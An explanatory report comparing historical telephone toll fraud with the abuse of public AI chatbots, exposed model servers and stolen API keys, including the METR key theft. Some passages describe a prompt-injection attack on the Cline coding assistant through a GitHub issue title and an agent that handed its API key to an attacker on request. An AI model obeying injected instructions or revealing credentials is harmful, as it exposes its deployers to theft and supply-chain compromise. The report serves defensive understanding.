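# Lessons from telephone toll fraud for abuse of publicly exposed AI agents

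## What do a hijacked telephone system and an exposed AI agent have in common?

Toll fraud is making telephone calls that are billed to someone who did not authorize them. The practice is about sixty years old. In a 1993 rule proposal, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service in the United States, cited industry and Secret Service estimates that toll fraud cost between $1 billion and $5 billion a year. The estimates ranged from roughly 0.6 to 3 percent of the industry's annual billings of about $175 billion, so the true loss was poorly known.

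Companies now make AI models accessible to anyone on the internet, and outsiders have begun to use the computing power behind them in much the same way. They often reach it through an AI agent, a program in which a language model works in repeated steps and can use tools such as search, code or payments, and the agent's owner is billed for the use.

### How a telephone call reached the bill

In the 1990s, a business with more than a few telephones often owned a private branch exchange (PBX), a switch that connected its extensions to each other and to the public network. When an employee dialled a number in another state, the call went through the PBX to the local telephone company and then to a long-distance carrier. The carrier logged the originating number, the number dialled and the length of the call, but not who made it. Each month, it billed whoever held the originating number by the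 minute, at the rate for each destination.

Many PBXs also had a remote access feature for staff on the road. The FCC's consumer alert *Telecommunications Toll Fraud* (1992) describes how it works. A salesperson calls the PBX from outside, enters an authorization code, hears a new dial tone and places a second call, which the carrier bills to the PBX owner. If the salesperson dialed in on an 800 number, the owner pays for both calls. A stranger who uses a computer to try codes until one works can make the same calls at the owner's expense.

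In September 1999, strangers, many of them in the New York area, called the 800 number of Gerri Murphy Realty, a real estate agency in Georgia, got an outside line through its switching system and made a large number of international calls. AT&T noticed the pattern and telephoned the agency, but the calls went on for days, and the two sides later disagreed about what AT&T had advised. AT&T billed the agency for all the calls and sued for $90,270.89. In *Gerri Murphy Realty, Inc. v. AT&T Corporation* (2001), the FCC decided that the agency owed the money because the calls had originated at its number.

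### How an AI request reaches the bill

Suppose a shop has an AI chat window on its website. The shop is the deployer, meaning it offers the AI to others and pays for it. When a visitor types a question, the shop's program adds its own instructions and sends the whole text to the model provider, the company that runs the model. The program also sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the shop's account. The key plays the same role as the originating number in a telephone call, because any request sent with it is charged to that account.

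The provider charges by the token, the unit in which models read and write text. *Pricing*, the price list of Claude's developer Anthropic, puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. For one of the strongest public models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens the model reads (input) and $40 per million tokens it writes (output). Some tools cost extra, such as web search at $10 per thousand searches.

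A single question therefore costs little. Nik Kale, a security specialist quoted in CIO.com's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), estimates that a customer asking about an order uses 200 to 300 tokens, and that someone who gets the same bot to solve a programming exercise uses more than 2,000. At Fable prices, 300 tokens would cost 1.2 cents and 2,000 would cost 8 cents, even if all of them were output tokens.

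Agents cost more because one message from a user can set off many billed model calls. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex:

1. The agent program sends the user's message to the model, together with instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as "run this command".
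3. If it requested a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything to the model again.
4. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool.

In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, a user's one-sentence request to fix failing tests leads to four model calls. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, then reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally reports that they pass. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. Unless the deployer limits steps or spending, the loop runs until the model finishes.

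Input cost grows faster than the number of calls, because each call sends the earlier text again. If the first call sends P tokens and each later call adds d more, n calls send nP + d·n(n−1)/2 input tokens in total. With P = 5,000 and d = 2,000, four calls send 32,000 input tokens, which cost about 26 cents at Fable's price. Forty calls send 1.76 million, which cost about $14, or 55 times as much for ten times as many calls.

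Providers reduce this cost through caching, a discount on text that the model has just processed. Fable's rate for cached input is $0.20 per million tokens, so the 1.68 million repeated tokens in the forty-call example would cost about 34 cents instead of $13.42. The discount applies only where the new request begins with exactly the same text as the old one. Agents are expensive even with caching. The research firm Gartner estimates that they can need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot exchange (Fortune, 2026).

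### Five shared features

The telephone system and the agent have the same economic structure, which comes down to five features.

1. **Use is metered.** Each extra minute or token adds to somebody's bill. Where it doesn't, the problem shrinks. Nader Henein, a Gartner analyst whom CIO.com also quoted, expects little damage from chatbot misuse at most large organizations, because they have flat-rate contracts or run their own models.

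2. **The payer is not the user.** The carrier billed the holder of the number, and the model provider bills the holder of the key. Neither has any contract with the person who is actually running up the charges.

3. **Strangers can get in by design.** The FCC leaned on this point in the Georgia case. An 800 number exists so that unknown people can call it, and in the regulator's view a customer who subscribes to one has implicitly authorized whatever calls arrive. A public chatbot works the same way. (An API key is more like a PBX authorization code, since the owner means to keep it secret.) Owners also leave doors open without meaning to. Tom's Hardware reported the case of Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant who woke to a Google Cloud bill of about $18,400 on an account with a budget of about $7. Davies said that nobody had stolen a key: the attacker had found the public web address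 of a service that Davies had published months earlier. Such addresses do not stay obscure for long. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy AI server that an internet scanning service found within three hours.

4. **One request does not show whether the owner wanted it.** The FCC saw no sign that AT&T could tell an authorized call from an unauthorized one. AT&T had noticed an odd pattern across many calls, and even then it had to ask the customer. A request that a thief sends with a valid API key likewise looks like one from the owner, and of the public chatbot Kale says that it "authenticates the session, not the intent". The likeness is looser here than elsewhere, though. A carrier billed from numbers and minutes, while a model provider's computers process the full text of every request. A programming exercise sent to a shop's customer service bot looks out of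 place to anyone who knows what the bot is for. What the provider usually lacks is the deployer's opinion on whether to allow it.

5. **The bill comes after the damage.** Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, an article for the identity-security company Okta, mentions a software architect who opened a bill in April and found $25,000 of usage that the architect had never authorized. Attackers who stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used up $600,000 of credits, and according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* nobody noticed for weeks. METR lost no money, since the model's developer had given it the credits for free. AI customers are better placed here than the Georgia agency was, because providers let them watch their usage between bills. That helps only those who look, or who have set up something that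 looks for them.

### Three kinds of abuse

People abuse AI services for different reasons, and the reason affects how large the bill can get.

Some outsiders want the service without paying for it. CIO.com's reporters, for instance, reproduced one of the viral examples of Amazon's customer service bot doing unrelated work, such as writing code or giving a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. Screenshots alone are poor evidence of such misuse. The restaurant chain Chipotle says that somebody faked a famous one of its bot writing code. A person who wants free answers takes only as many as they can use, so each person does modest damage.

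Other abusers resell access. Kirk's team found a service called Poison Claude, with nearly 900 active users, that sold cheap access to Anthropic's models by hoarding the $100 bonus credits that Amazon's cloud business gives customers. A reseller will take as much as its buyers want, which can be a lot when the discount is 70 to 90 percent.

The third motive is malice. The attacker's aim is to cost the victim money, which is usually called denial of wallet. Golan (2024), in *Denial of Wallet in AI*, describes an attacker who forces an application to do expensive work at its owner's expense. When an AI agent tried to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet routing, people there deliberately wasted its paid cloud traffic, and *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* puts the operator's bill at $6,531.30. This kind of attacker has no target amount, so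 the attack ends only when the victim's limits stop it or the attacker gets bored or finds it too expensive to continue.

Security writers often use another term, LLMjacking, for using someone else's paid or self-hosted model through stolen credentials or an unprotected server. The term describes how someone gets access but not their motive. A student writing an essay, a reseller with hundreds of customers, or someone with a grudge can all use the same stolen key.

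### Where the likeness may fail

Three differences could upset any lesson that AI companies draw from the telephone.

An attacker earns no commission on stolen tokens. On the telephone network, the carrier at the receiving end collects part of the charge for a call, so some people could make money from the call itself, whatever anyone said on it. In *All American Telephone Company, et al v. FCC, et al* (2017), a US Court of Appeals described local carriers that tried to inflate the number of calls they connected to collect more of these charges. A model provider keeps what it charges for tokens, so an attacker who wants to profit from stolen ones has to use the output or sell it.

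AI requests also vary in cost far more than minutes of talk do. A telephone call cost its rate multiplied by its length, and an hour of talk on one line took an hour to use. A single request to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* can contain up to 922,000 input tokens and produce up to 128,000 output tokens. At OpenAI's listed basic rates of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the largest possible request costs $15.62, while a 300-token exchange costs at most 1.5 cents. One request can cost a thousand times as much as another, even before an agent loop multiplies the cost, so a defence that counts requests the way a carrier might have counted calls will miss most of the difference.

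The last difference is that a language model takes instructions in ordinary language, and it may follow instructions that an outsider has slipped into the text it reads. A PBX compared the digits it received with the digits in its memory, so no wording could change the result. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose makers had an automated AI workflow on the code-sharing site GitHub. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by filing a report. On January 28 an attacker filed one whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a particular software package. The attacker then exploited further weaknesses, and the malicious package went out in an official Cline update.

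Some toll fraud worked by deceiving people. In a 1992 alert, the FCC warned that callers could get operators to bill a call to a third person's line, and that impostors claiming to be investigators could talk subscribers into accepting the charges. An exposed agent answers anyone at any hour, as a PBX does, and like an operator, it can to some extent be deceived by what a caller says.

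## How did telephone toll fraud work, and who made money from it?

Toll fraud began with people tricking the telephone network's switches. Until the late 1970s, long-distance exchanges in the United States controlled calls with audible tones sent over the same circuits that carried people's voices. Engineers call this in-band signalling. Anyone who could play the right tones into a telephone could operate the network.

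### Tones in the voice channel

While a circuit between two exchanges was idle, each end played a steady 2,600-hertz tone on it. To place a call, one exchange stopped its tone, and the silence signalled the start of a call to the other. The first exchange then sent the telephone number as pairs of tones, one pair per digit, with special pairs marking the beginning and end. AT&T's technical journal printed the frequencies in 1960.

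A blue box was a device that produced the same tones at the press of a button. With one of them, a free call took four steps:

1. The caller dialled a toll-free 800 number, so the local exchange had nothing to charge for.
2. While the number rang, the caller held the box to the mouthpiece and played 2,600 hertz. The distant exchange registered a hang-up and marked the circuit as idle.
3. The local exchange kept the connection open, because it checked the voltage on the caller's line and ignored the tone. When the caller stopped the tone, the distant exchange prepared for a new call.
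4. The caller keyed in another number, anywhere in the world, and the distant exchange connected it.

In an Esquire article, Rosenbaum (1971) describes a man who did this with a car rental company's 800 number and then tried London. The people who built and sold the boxes made money, typically charging $800 to $1,000 each. Parts were cheap, and a tape recorder could do the same job. By January 1976 the customers included more than hobbyists. *Some Historical Documents*, Exploding the Phone's collection on the history of telephone hacking, lists a front-page Wall Street Journal story from that month about blue boxes spreading to "the Well-Heeled".

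In the 1950s, AT&T had rejected the fix, a separate channel for signalling, as too expensive. The first such link opened in May 1976, between Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago (Ritchie and Menard, *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, 1978). The new links carried all control information on paths that customers could not reach, so tones in the voice channel no longer worked as signals (Dahlbom and Ryan, 1978, in an article of the same title). Replacing the old circuits took years. Blue boxes were of little use in the United States by the 1980s, but software pirates in Europe were still playing signalling tones from their computers in the early 1990s.

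The attack on the AI coding assistant Cline worked similarly, with an outsider putting an instruction where the system expected only content. AT&T could solve its problem by moving the instructions elsewhere, but a language model still receives a shop's instructions to its chatbot and a visitor's question as one text.

### Card numbers, access codes and cloned phones

A calling card let a traveller charge a call from any telephone to an account at home by giving a number and a PIN. Thieves needed no equipment to steal the number. In its 1992 alert, the FCC warned that they watched people dial at payphones, listened while callers read their numbers to an operator, or telephoned cardholders and asked them to verify the number. Some thieves sold the numbers. Carriers had a reasonable defence, because they checked each card call against a database before connecting it and could block a card whose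 use had suddenly jumped.

A stranger who came in through a PBX's remote access feature faced no such check. The carrier saw a call from a paying customer's number. The only barrier was the authorization code, and short codes are easy to guess. Suppose a PBX uses four-digit codes, 100 employees have one each, and a computer can try one code every 30 seconds. On average, one guess in a hundred succeeds, so the computer needs about 50 minutes to find a working code. With eight-digit codes, it would need about a million guesses, which would take about 347 days.

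The FCC therefore advised businesses to use codes with as many digits as possible, delete the manufacturer's default codes, and consider greeting callers with a recorded voice instead of a steady tone, which a computer can recognize more easily. Such measures did not always work. Perkin-Elmer, a maker of scientific instruments, told the FCC that strangers had run up $250,000 in calls even though the company had installed additional access codes.

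Attackers could also make outside calls without dialing in through the remote access feature. Some voicemail systems gave callers a dial tone after they had finished with their messages. In a scheme that American prosecutors say Noor Aziz of Karachi led, hackers called company switches to find unused extensions, then reprogrammed them to make unlimited long-distance calls. *Pakistani Citizen Admits Laundering Millions From Massive Computer Hacking And Telecommunications Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, describes how the money moved. Aziz remained a fugitive, but his money launderer, Muhammad Sohail Qasmani, pleaded guilty.

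Fraudsters also avoided paying for cellular calls by faking a phone's identity. In the early 1990s, a cellular phone transmitted its telephone number and an electronic serial number, which the carrier used to identify whom to bill. At first, fraudsters changed one or the other after every call, which they called tumbling. This worked because the switch connected each call before the carrier could establish that no such customer existed. Carriers responded by checking the pair of numbers before connecting a call. Fraudsters got past that check by cloning, which meant programming a real customer's pair into another phone and using it until someone noticed. The FCC reported industry estimates that cellular fraud of all kinds cost carriers $100 million to $300 million a year.

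### Selling calls to the public

A thief could make money from a stolen card number, a PBX code or a cloned phone by selling calls for less than the carrier charged. Buyers might be immigrants who wanted to call home, or people who didn't want the call traced to them. The Secret Service told the FCC that drug traffickers used cloned phones.

Call selling tends to leave a record of calls that real people wanted to make. AT&T alerted Chartways, a company that owned a PBX, to an unusual volume of calls from it to Pakistan. The Gerri Murphy Realty calls, which came largely from the New York area and went abroad, also fit the pattern, although this does not prove that anyone sold them.

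The income of a seller of stolen calls depends on the number of customers. If each buyer talks for 20 minutes, selling 72,000 minutes takes 3,600 buyers. The seller has to find them, collect their money and keep the line working while they talk. The seller also has to charge well below the legal price, so the business shrinks when ordinary calls become cheap. Resellers of stolen AI access have the same constraints.

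### Collecting a share of the charge

With international revenue share fraud (IRSF), fraudsters no longer needed customers. The fraudster calls a number whose holder receives part of the charge, and nobody has to speak. The lines that Aziz allegedly controlled were presented as chat lines, adult entertainment and psychic hotlines, but telephone company staff who called to check heard fake ringing, fake password prompts or music.

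The money moves because each carrier on an international route bills the carrier before it. Schneier (2016), in *International Phone Fraud Tactics*, relays the account of a caller who dialled Cuba and reached an audiobook recording. The last carrier had only pretended to connect the call to Cuba, but it charged the previous carrier Cuban rates. That carrier charged the one before it, back to the caller's own telephone company.

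*Understanding and Detecting International Revenue Share Fraud* (Sahin and Francillon, 2021) explains how low prices lead honest carriers to send calls through fraudulent ones. A carrier usually has several routes to a foreign number and may automatically choose the cheapest. A fraudulent carrier offers an unusually low price to attract calls, then diverts them to a business that pays people to generate calls. Because carriers keep their routing agreements confidential, the victim's carrier often cannot find out who diverted the call.

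Those businesses openly advertise what they call international premium rate numbers. The official international range for such services begins with +979, but none of the 3.1 million test numbers that Sahin and Francillon collected from the businesses' websites were in that range. More than half were mobile numbers in ordinary national ranges. Fraudsters use the test numbers to check that a call from a particular line will reach the right destination before they start the fraud.

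The researchers also caught a diversion as it happened. They had a small European carrier route 10,000 unused numbers to a computer that logged incoming calls. Nobody should have called these numbers, but 117 calls from 48 countries arrived within five days in January 2017. A few days earlier, the researchers had made 30 test calls from Germany. Somebody else answered them, so none reached the computer, and the researchers paid for an average of a minute and a half per call. A successfully diverted call never reaches the computer, so the log contains mostly failed diversions. The 259 calls logged over almost three years are therefore a poor guide to the volume of fraud.

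### One weekend's bill

Suppose a fraudster controls 20 lines of a company's PBX from 8 p.m. on Friday until 8 a.m. on Monday. Over those 60 hours, the lines can carry 72,000 minutes of calls. Sahin and Francillon give an example of how carriers might divide a charge of $1 a minute, and the table applies it to these minutes.

| Who | Keeps per minute | Keeps for the weekend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The victim's own carrier | $0.30 | $21,600 |
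| An honest carrier in between | $0.20 | $14,400 |
| The carrier that diverts the calls | $0.30 | $21,600 |
| The business that supplies the number | $0.10 | $7,200 |
| The fraudster | $0.10 | $7,200 |
| The victim pays | $1.00 | $72,000 |

If the victim pays, the victim's carrier earns three times as much as the fraudster, and 10 cents a minute more than it would have earned on the legitimate route in the same example. If the victim refuses and the carrier still pays the next carrier its 70 cents a minute, the carrier loses $50,400. Carriers therefore have a strong reason to withhold that payment, but they need others to cooperate.

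Actual rates vary widely. BGR's *Hackers Perfect A New Way To Steal Money* (2014), based on a New York Times investigation, puts the charge at more than $1 a minute. According to TechSpot's *Attackers are hacking company landlines to place billions in illegal calls*, hackers who lease the numbers make up to 24 cents of that, which would be $17,280 for the weekend. The International Business Times gives 50 cents to $3 a minute as the typical price of a premium line, so the victim's bill could be $36,000 to $216,000. At the low end, Sahin and Francillon cite a payout of $0.00013 a minute for some destinations, which would earn the fraudster only $9.36. The fraudster's earnings therefore depend on the destination as well as the number of minutes.

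Twenty lines is a modest assumption. Hackers with fast computers could forward as many as 220 minutes' worth of calls every minute, according to NDTV, which also drew on the Times. At that speed, 72,000 minutes would take about five and a half hours. The Times described a seven-person architecture firm in Georgia from whose lines hackers made $166,000 worth of calls in one weekend, to places such as Gambia, Somalia and the Maldives. In 2012, similar attacks left 26 small businesses around Albany, New York, with bills of up to $200,000 each.

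Fraudsters favor weekends because fewer people are watching. Adam Finch, whom Rhysider interviewed on the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, learned about a weekend attack only a month later, from a bill $24,000 higher than usual.

Toll fraud paid its organizers well. Between November 2008 and the end of 2012, Qasmani moved about $19.6 million to some 650 recipients in at least ten countries, including the hackers and the people who dialled. OCCRP's *US Jails Man For Laundering Millions In Hacking Scheme* (2017) puts the victims' total losses at more than $70 million. The laundered sum is at most 28 percent of the losses, close to the 24 cents in the dollar that the Times reported, although Qasmani may not have handled all the proceeds. The number of businesses leasing out phone numbers also grew, from 17 in 2009 to 85 in 2014, according to BGR. In 2011, the FBI and Philippine police arrested four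 men over $2 million in fraudulent calls. The revenue went to a militant group that American officials believe financed the 2008 attacks in Mumbai.

### Text messages on request

IRSF needs a line on which somebody else pays for outgoing calls. Many company login pages now provide something similar. They send a code to whatever telephone number is entered, and the company pays for each message or call at a price that depends on the destination. In SMS pumping, an attacker repeatedly submits numbers whose carrier shares its revenue with the attacker, and never enters the codes.

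A version of the fraud that used voice calls was the first to become widely known. *Stealing Money from ISPs Through Premium Rate Calls* (Schneier, 2016) describes how it could target Instagram, Google and Microsoft, which could all read a login code aloud over the telephone but did not properly check whether the number was a premium one. Microsoft's system would make a virtually unlimited number of simultaneous calls to a single premium number. A researcher reported the flaw to the three companies before criminals could build a business on it there, so the case shows that the method could work but not how much money it cost.

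Gusto, a payroll software company, was a victim of toll fraud. *Understanding IRSF Fraud*, by two Gusto engineers (Van and Sivasubramanian, 2025), describes how fraudsters use forms that send login codes by text or voice call and split the revenue with telecom operators. According to the paper, a company can lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars before it notices.

SMS pumping is the telephone fraud most similar to the abuse of a public chatbot. The attacker uses a public form the way its owner built it to work, without stealing a password, and each submission costs the owner money. Unlike an SMS pumper, an attacker who floods a chatbot receives no commission from a carrier.

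### How much did it cost?

Nobody has a good measure of toll fraud losses. The FCC's range for the early 1990s was $1 billion to $5 billion a year. It is also unclear what counts as a loss. When someone buys a stolen call for a fraction of its price, the carrier has not necessarily lost the full price, since the buyer might never have made the call otherwise. In international revenue share fraud (IRSF), by contrast, the victim's carrier pays out real money.

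The loss estimate the industry now quotes most often comes from the Communications Fraud Control Association, a non-profit whose members include carriers, banks, vendors and police. TNS, which sells fraud detection to carriers, reports that the association's 2025 survey put worldwide losses at $41.82 billion, up from $38.95 billion in 2023.

Much of that sum is not toll fraud as this report uses the term. The five costliest types in the survey are two kinds of subscription fraud (signing up under a false or stolen identity, or with no intention of paying), targeted scams, account takeover, and mass phishing by email and text. Together they account for $24.46 billion, or 58 percent of the sum. IRSF is not among them, so it must have cost less than the smallest of the five, which cost $4.68 billion. The same association estimated IRSF at $6.10 billion in 2017. IRSF may have declined since then,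 but the survey is too weak to show it.

Eric Priezkalns, who publishes the trade website Commsrisk, wrote the most detailed criticism, which concerned the 2019 edition. In Commsrisk's *How Many Telcos Did the CFCA Global Fraud Survey*, he worked out the sample size from the association's own percentages. The percentages for one question were all multiples of 1.64, or one in 61, so only 61 carriers had answered it. More than 55 percent of responses came from Western Europe and North America. In Commsrisk's *A Breakdown of the CFCA Fraud Survey Results*, he added that a fifth of respondents monitored less than a tenth of their own revenue for fraud, and that the survey mixed losses to customers with losses to carriers.

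His strongest point concerns the formula. Each respondent chose a range, such as 1 to 2 percent of revenue. The association averaged the midpoints of these ranges and multiplied the result by global telecom revenue. In 2019 that gave 1.74 percent, or $28.3 billion. A range of 1 to 2 percent would have been roughly $16 billion to $33 billion. If the 2025 survey used the same method, its 7 percent rise since 2023 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

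Priezkalns headed a rival association and was plainly angry, but his arithmetic holds up. In *Top Fraud Issues for Telecommunications*, FICO, which sells anti-fraud software and now sponsors the CFCA, also questioned how representative the sample was. Commsrisk also notes that most carriers in these surveys put their own fraud losses below 1 percent of revenue but guess that other carriers lose more.

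Loss figures also changed as news outlets repeated them. NDTV reported that losses had risen by nearly $1 billion between 2011 and 2013, to $4.73 billion, an increase of about a quarter. BGR, working from the same Times story, wrote that they had risen *from* almost $1 billion, which would be a nearly fivefold increase.

### Why the fraud kept moving

In October 1992 the FCC held a hearing on toll fraud with eighteen witnesses from carriers, customers, equipment makers and the police. The FCC summarized the record as showing that fraud "migrates" from one area of telecommunications to others as detection and prevention improve. By its account, carriers' networks were the main target until the mid-1980s. When carriers blocked the primitive tricks with tones, fraudsters began using computers to get into the networks, and then moved on to equipment that customers owned, above all the PBX.

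In written comments to the FCC on an insurance company's petition about who should pay for toll fraud, companies and trade groups gave two explanations for why fraud had moved from calling cards to PBXs. An association of securities firms, whose members owned PBXs, said that carriers had cracked down hard on card fraud and that hackers had gone where the carriers had no incentive to stop them. Carriers bore most losses on cards, because federal law limited a cardholder's liability to $50, but they could bill a PBX owner for all the fraudulent calls. AT&T said that each card call went through a database, which gave the carrier a chance to block it, and that calls from a PBX did not. Both explanations can be true, and both imply that fraud moves to where there is the least checking.

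The evidence that fraudsters switched methods comes from statements to the FCC, and some commenters on the petition wanted the FCC to shift costs to somebody else. Nobody followed individual fraudsters from one method to the next or measured whether total losses fell. New opportunities must explain part of the change. Businesses were buying switches with remote access during the same years, and the FCC observed that the technologies offering users the most convenience and flexibility were often the most likely to open up new kinds of fraud. The clearest single case of migration is cellular fraud, where checking calls in advance greatly reduced tumbling while cloning kept growing.

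Some fixes also hurt people who had nothing to do with the fraud. In 2005, after fraudsters diverted calls to numbers in the Pacific Islands, carriers that had lost money began blocking all calls there. People in some parts of the world could no longer phone the islands, which lost much of their income from incoming calls. Fraudsters had plenty of other destinations. The test numbers that Sahin and Francillon collected between 2016 and 2019 covered 238 of the world's 247 dialling destinations, and the two busiest suppliers replaced their numbers about every five days.

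## How do outsiders use AI services at someone else's expense?

Outsiders get free use of other people's AI in three main ways. They put unrelated questions to a company's public chatbot, connect to a model server that its owner has left open, or steal the credentials of a paying account. The possible damage rises in that order. A chatbot user gets only what the bot will answer, and an open server can do only so much work in a day, but someone with stolen credentials can usually spend as much as the account allows.

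### Free answers from a support chatbot

A support chatbot is often a general-purpose model that has been given a page of instructions about orders and opening hours. The instructions don't remove the model's other abilities, so it can still write programs. Nik Kale, in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, calls such instructions a suggestion rather than an enforcement mechanism.

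The documented cases are small, such as the short program and the bolognese recipe that people got from Amazon's bot. A screenshot of Chipotle's bot is disputed. The company's spokeswoman said the bot uses no generative AI, but she did not answer follow-up questions about what it does use.

Justin St-Maurice of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group doubts that many people will use company bots this way. He points out that ChatGPT has free accounts and calls a company's support bot "probably the worst tool for this." Kale disagrees, because free accounts cut people off after a few complex questions, while company bots often have no limit and run stronger models. The two may be picturing different people. A shop's bot is worth the trouble for someone who wants thousands of answers and can write a program to collect them, but not for someone with one question.

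Nobody quoted in the article has measured how common this is, but three of them assume a figure of about 5 percent. Kale says freeloaders could make up 5 percent of a company's traffic. Brian Levine, a cybersecurity consultant, advises companies to design for a situation where 5 percent of traffic will be attempts to get around the bot's restrictions. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst, says that if 5 to 8 percent of traffic were off-purpose or very complex, it could account for a quarter or more of what the company spends on the model.

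Gogia's arithmetic is correct. Suppose a company has a million chats a month, of which 95 percent use 300 tokens and 5 percent use 2,000. At Fable's output price, the short chats cost $11,400 and the long ones cost $4,000, so 5 percent of the chats account for 26 percent of the bill. But $4,000 a month is a nuisance to a company with a million chats, and a shop with ten thousand chats would lose $40 a month.

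Keeping the bot on topic is hard because filters strict enough to stop programming exercises also tend to stop some real customers. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester suggests replacing the general model with a small one that covers only the company's subject, such as the ingredients in its products. By her account this is the most expensive solution, and it is hard to justify for $40 a month. St-Maurice gives a better reason to worry. He thinks a visitor who gets free code from a bot will wonder what else it will do, and a bot that can issue refunds or look up customers can give away more than tokens.

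### Model servers left open

A program can skip the chat window and send requests straight to the address the window uses. If that address has no login and no usage limit, anyone's software can use the chatbot as a free model. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* lists such chatbots among the targets of a campaign known as Operation Bizarre Bazaar, along with model servers that accept requests from anyone who can reach them.

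Many of these servers run Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama does not require a password by default, which is harmless as long as only the same computer can connect to it. But some owners make it reachable from elsewhere, perhaps so they can use it from a laptop, and then anyone who finds the address can use it too. Internet scans have found about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers.

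Outsiders can find exposed AI servers with little effort because search engines such as Shodan and Censys list machines that respond on the internet. Techzine reports that attempts on a server began within hours of its appearing in these lists. According to the cloud-security company Sysdig, the people behind Bizarre Bazaar used the lists to scan for AI servers, checked which ones worked, and sold access to them through the website silver.inc. Techzine reports that the site covered more than 30 providers.

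Researchers recorded 35,000 attack sessions in the campaign, an average of 972 a day, which implies a period of about 36 days. The count is good evidence that the attacks were persistent, but it is poor evidence of their cost because a session could be a single failed attempt or a long stretch of stolen use.

When an open server runs its own model, the machine's speed limits the losses. At 50 tokens a second, it would produce 4.3 million tokens a day. That many tokens would cost $173 at Fable's output price, but the models people run at home are weaker than Fable and worth less. The owner pays for electricity or the rented machine, not for tokens, and finds that the model has become slow.

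The limit disappears if the open server forwards requests to a paid provider and adds the owner's key to each one. A stranger can then run up charges without seeing the key. Jesse Davies's $18,400 Google Cloud bill came through a public address of this general sort. Techzine's list of targets also included MCP servers, which connect models to tools and data, so an intruder may gain access to those rather than to computing power.

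### The theft from METR

The theft from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, began with an open server and led to a stolen key. METR (2026) published its own account of the theft on August 31.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented computer in Amazon's cloud. The researcher had deliberately made the agents' control page reachable from the internet, behind a Google sign-in. The computer held an API key for METR's general account, which gave access to public models.

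The control page was "vibe-coded", meaning that somebody had described it to an AI and let the AI write the code. Its sign-in check failed open, which means it let everyone in when it broke. An owner soon notices a check that locks everyone out, but this failure gave the researcher no sign of a problem, and the page stayed open to the whole internet for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker searched public records of new websites for names that suggested AI agents. Getting an API key then took no technical skill, because an agent supplied its key when the attacker asked. The attacker also added their own login to the computer so they could return, and used stolen credentials for three weeks. The theft lasted much longer than the sign-in flaw because a copied key works until somebody cancels it.

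Attackers used a stolen METR API key to consume about $600,000 worth of AI credits, or roughly $28,600 a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that this sum is a commercial value and not a direct loss, because the credits were free. The developer lost the computing time.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. First, its staff are used to experiments that consume huge numbers of tokens and, from testing unreleased models, to strange error messages, including notices that an account had hit its rate limit. Many of these were spurious. Second, METR's internal dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all users at the time. Third, METR was not paying for the tokens, so its usage had no natural ceiling, and there was no way to set a limit on a key of that type.

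METR received no bill, which matters because many victims of toll fraud found out from theirs. Adam Finch learned of his weekend attack from a bill that came a month later. Large experiments can also hide misuse, even on a paying customer's account. Spending of $28,600 a day would stand out on an account that usually spends $50, but could easily pass for research on one that runs big evaluations.

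METR's staff eventually realized that the increase was not part of an evaluation and traced it to the researcher's computer. They revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine, and told the AI company. METR's security consultant, Calif, checked the findings and did its own assessment, and METR concluded that the attacker had obtained only the one key. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines, and researchers now need a security review before they put an application on the public internet. It has also reduced false alarms and added spending alerts to keys where possible. An alert would have helped in March if someone had read it, but it would not have stopped the spending.

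METR, which handles unreleased models, had taken precautions. It had a security certification and kept its most sensitive material behind separate barriers. Those barriers worked, and the stolen key gave access only to public models. But METR had designed them to protect secrets, and a key to public models is already valuable to someone who wants free computing power.

Attackers targeted METR again in May. After a tip-off, METR watched them probe its public systems, with AI agents doing much of the searching. They seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to the strongest models. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that could have revealed unpublished results, including some from non-public models. The attackers briefly interacted with the tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. An independent researcher found it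 and reported it for a reward.

### Stolen keys and cloud credentials

Most thieves can use a stolen access key instead of asking an agent. People publish keys by accident in shared code, leave them in the part of a website that runs in visitors' browsers, or give them to someone who sends a convincing email. Other people run programs that constantly search for exposed keys. The security firm Entro Labs posted working Amazon cloud keys on public sites such as GitHub. According to GBHackers (2025), strangers began exploring what the keys could do after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest. The researchers put the keys where thieves were most likely to look, so a key in a less obvious place might last longer. Still, an owner who notices the mistake a few hours later is probably too late.

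A stolen API key for a model gives access only to models. Stolen cloud credentials, which let an employee or a program act inside a company's cloud account, can do more harm. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, from 2024, describes thieves who at first used whatever models the victim had already switched on. Within a few months, they were trying to use the stolen credentials to switch on models themselves, so even a company that has never used AI could receive a large bill for it.

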